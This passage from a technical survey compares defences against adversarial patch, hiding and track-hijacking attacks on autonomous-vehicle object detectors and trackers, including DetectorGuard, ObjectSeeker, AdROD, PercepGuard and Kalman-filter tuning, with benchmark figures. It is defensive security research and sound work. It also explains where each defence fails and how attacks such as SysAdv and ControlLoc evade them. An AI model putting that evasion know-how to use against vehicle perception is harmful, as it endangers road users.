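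### Defences with a proof

An attacker who knows a defence can often optimise a new patch against it. A certified defence rules this out for some objects by proving that no patch of a given size can hide them.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, presented the first such defence for hiding patches. A second network estimates where in the image there are objects, and DetectorGuard raises an alert if it finds one where the ordinary detector has drawn no box. The second network resists patches because each of its features depends on only a small part of the image. If that part is r pixels wide and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, a patch of width p affects at most

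⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, that is 8 in each direction, or 64 of the 6,400 features in an image of 640 by 640 pixels. The network can then limit the influence of so few features, for example by majority vote. For a certified object, DetectorGuard either detects part of it or raises an alert.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) outputs a bounding box instead of an alert. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides, which makes 120 masked images. Some of these masks cover the whole patch, wherever it is.

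Suppose the image is 620 pixels wide, so that the vertical lines are 20 pixels apart. A car 100 pixels high extends from x = 200 to x = 400, and a patch covers part of it from x = 210 to x = 250. Blacking out everything left of x = 260 removes the patch. If the detector still recognises the car, it draws a box around the visible part, which is 14,000 of the car's 20,000 pixels.

ObjectSeeker discards this box as a duplicate only if a box from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker could try to provoke such a box, but that box would cover more than 0.6 × 14,000 / 20,000, or 42%, of the car. Either way, the output contains a box on the car.

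A certificate requires this to work for every possible patch position. If the patch is in the middle of the car, from x = 280 to x = 320, the vertical masks leave at most 80 of the car's 200 pixels visible. If the detector can't recognise the car from those, or from the parts above or below the patch, the car gets no certificate. An attack may still fail, but there is no proof that it will.

The guarantee also barely constrains the box's position. In the main tests, any box that overlaps the object counts as a detection, even one that fills the whole image. The guarantee would not stop a hijacking, because a false box shifted by a third of the car's width still covers two thirds of the car, so it counts as a detection.

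On the driving dataset KITTI, with one square patch covering 1% of the image, the two defences certified these shares of objects:

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard (%) | ObjectSeeker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 24.2 | 82.3 |
| Close to the object | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| On the object | 0.7 | 10.3 |

Stop-sign attacks usually put the patch on the sign, where even ObjectSeeker gives no guarantee for nine out of ten objects. Its guarantee covers even fewer objects when attackers use more patches. In a small test on everyday images, it certified 5.1% of objects against two half-size patches on the object, compared with 18.0% against a single patch in the full test.

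Neither defence reduced average precision on normal KITTI images by more than 0.3 points. DetectorGuard roughly doubled the computing time and raised a false alert on 0.2% of images, which would be one every 17 seconds at 30 frames a second. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker took almost 97 times as long as the undefended detector. Xiang and colleagues ran ObjectSeeker at 25 images a second by using fewer lines, smaller images and eight graphics cards.

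### AdROD: a detector that keeps changing

AdROD randomly varies the detector's weights so that an attacker can't know them in advance. For each frame, a generator network turns random numbers into weight changes, producing ten different detectors. A patch optimised on one detector should work less well on the others.

Generating every weight anew would take a generator with 635 million parameters. AdROD instead adds the product of two thin matrices to each layer's original weights Θ:

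Θ′ = Θ + B · A.

For a layer with 256 by 256 weights, B and A together contain 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. The full generator needs about 10 million parameters.

AdROD uses the same random numbers to shuffle the pixels within each 4-by-4 block before a detector processes the image. The shuffling breaks up the patch, but the detectors are trained to handle it. In a test, SysAdv, the attack designed around the braking distance, succeeded 61.3% of the time against varied weights alone, 49.8% against shuffling alone and 19.5% against both.

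Accepting every box from ten detectors would also let in many false ones. The continuous version, AdROD-I, therefore keeps low-confidence boxes only where the detectors disagree most about whether an object exists. A patch tends to fool only some of the detectors, whereas they tend to agree on ordinary false detections.

Wu and colleagues compared the defences on digitally attacked images. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or placed its box badly:

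| Defence | SysAdv on stop signs (%) | Rectangular patch on people (%) | Wide patch near traffic lights (%) | Fixed patch on cars (%) | mAP without attack | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 91.3 | 56.2 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0 | 67.6 | 48.3 | 61.4 | 53.9 | 1 |
| ObjectSeeker | 65.1 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 91.3 | 55.7 | 96.6 |
| AdROD-I | 19.5 | 17.2 | 20.2 | 24.7 | 54.1 | 13.1 |

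AdROD-I matches adversarial training on stop signs and is much better on everything else, although its training uses no attacked images. It gave weaker protection in a third-party test with a car at 20 km/h, where two printed patches still succeeded in 22% and 31% of frames.

The researchers also tested attackers who know everything about AdROD except the random numbers it draws while running. These attackers generated their own sample detectors and optimised a patch on all of them at once. Their best success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for a patch made without this knowledge. A second attack also tried to make the detectors agree with one another, and did worse.

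This is good evidence, but it may partly reflect a weak attack. Ten sample detectors should represent AdROD better than two, but the patches optimised on ten were weaker. They hid the sign from the undefended detector only 22% to 33% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding one patch that works on so many detectors. An attacker with a better optimiser or more time might find one.

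AdROD-I processes only 5.4 frames a second on an embedded computer. AdROD-II, a version that needs less computation, normally runs the original detector with a tracker and generates new detectors only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly for three frames. It adds 3% to the computing time when it isn't generating detectors, and handles about 14 frames a second under attack. In simulation, neither version missed a stop sign at speeds up to 35 km/h, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one at 40 km/h.

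AdROD-II can't react to an object that never had a track. Its developers consider it difficult in practice to hide an object continuously, and in their outdoor test the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, which gave the tracker time to start. But in the earlier test by Wang's team, a SysAdv patch hid a sign in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 metres, so AdROD-II would have had few detections from which to start a track. Neither version addresses false objects.

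### Checking whether an object behaves like its label

PercepGuard uses the fact that cars and pedestrians move differently. According to *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a second network predicts an object's class from its sequence of bounding boxes alone. If the detector labels a car as a pedestrian but the boxes have the shape and motion of a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

The defence works well against the attack it was designed for. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports that it detected 99% of attacks in the original tests, with 5% false alarms. *Fight Fire with Fire* re-tested it on a smaller set of 147 sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians, and measured an F1 score of 0.78 (F1 combines precision and recall).

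PercepGuard offers little protection when the label stays correct. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted boxes slightly to mislead the prediction module, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

In 2020, Li and Velipasalar proposed a method that checks whether detections are stable. It runs the detector on each frame and on a copy with fewer brightness levels, since adversarial patterns tend to be more sensitive to such changes than real objects are. It then measures how much the two sets of boxes differ, giving small boxes less weight, and combines the results of three consecutive frames.

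Combining three frames raised accuracy against a strong white-box attack from 72% to 85%. The gain is uncertain because another table in the paper lists nearly 84% for single frames in what seems to be the same setting. Li and Velipasalar did not test an attacker who optimises the pattern to survive the reduction in brightness levels.

Other checks compare an object's position with its expected motion. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a 98% success rate in detecting false cars in lidar scans. *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a network that learns what is normal across overlapping cameras and successive frames. In a case study from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a driving agent based on a language model detected that the car ahead had suddenly moved to the next lane,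 a much larger jump than a hijacking needs.

### Why a hijacked track looks normal

In the earlier hijacking example, three misplaced boxes gave a car's track a false sideways velocity of 10 pixels per frame. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and spans 100 pixels in the image, that is 5.4 metres per second at 30 frames a second. Cars crossing a junction often move that fast across the image, so a check that tests only whether the object moves like a car would not flag the false velocity.

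The first false box is more suspicious because it jumps 60 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, but real detections jitter too. After the attack, the Kalman filter smooths the false path.

Ma and colleagues tested several defences against ControlLoc, their hijacking attack, which uses a screen. The attack evaded PercepGuard in 98.8% of cases and PhySense, which checks an object's appearance, movement and interactions with other objects, in 89.2%. A third defence, VOGUES, compares tracking with estimates of body pose. It was designed for single-object tracking, and with several objects it raised false alarms in 95% of normal cases.

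They also tried to remove the pattern from the image using compression, added noise and several kinds of smoothing. Only a median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, partly worked, and it made the detector less accurate. When lidar was the main sensor, it often corrected the false position.

Future hijackings may not need a screen. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage whose effect on the detector changes with the viewing angle. As the car drives past, the detected 3D box drifts smoothly. In a case study, this drift led to unnecessary braking.

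AdvTraj needs only a person walking in an unexpected way, so it leaves even less for a defence to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest changing the tracker. Depth measurements would separate people who overlap in the image, and a more flexible motion model could follow sudden stops.

Comparing appearance also helps, unless the tracker relies on it too much. StrongSORT, which combines appearance with an adaptive filter, never confused two differently dressed people in the real-world tests. DeepSORT, which matches mainly by appearance, confused such pairs in 22.5% to 30% of cases even without an attack. But in simulated driving scenes with computed paths and identical-looking pedestrians, the attack succeeded against StrongSORT 77% to 85% of the time.

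### Tuning the tracker

Changing a tracker's settings costs no computing time, but each change that helps against one attack has a drawback:

| Change | Helps against | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reserved age (R) | hiding an object that already has a track | a false or hijacked track lasts longer |
| Higher hit count (H) | brief false objects | real objects get a track later, including a car whose track was hijacked |
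| Less trust in new detections | hijacking | the track reacts late to real movements |

At 30 frames a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres before a hijacked track expires if R is 60, and about 3 metres if R is 6. Lowering R shortens this distance, but the tracker can then delete a real pedestrian's track after a short gap in detection.

The weight the filter gives to new detections involves a similar trade-off. In the hijacking example, with gains of 0.5 for position and 0.1 for velocity, two false boxes detached the track. With gains of 0.2 and 0.02, the attacker needs five. But if the self-driving car turns and a real car's box suddenly starts moving by 15 pixels per frame, the original filter falls at most 22 pixels behind, while the lower-gain filter is 36 pixels behind by the third frame. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the lower-gain filter then loses the car without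 any attack.

Wang and colleagues warn that adjusting the motion model to resist AdvTraj has the same drawback, because the normal settings already fit common movements. Retuning may not help much anyway, since ControlLoc remained effective when Ma and colleagues varied the filter's assumed detection noise from 0.1 to 10.

One proposed defence is to manage unmatched tracks more strictly, for example by giving each one a confidence score. If that score falls with every missed detection, a hijacked track would soon lose its influence on the planner, but so would the track of a pedestrian whom a patch hides from the detector. The tracker would need more information than the number of misses to tell the two apart.

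When a hijacked car's true box returns, it has no history and appears close to where the car's old track began to drift. A tracker could treat this combination as a possible clue and reconnect the box to the old track. But it might then make mistakes in ordinary traffic, for instance when a car changes lanes, reveals another car ahead of it and goes undetected for a few frames.
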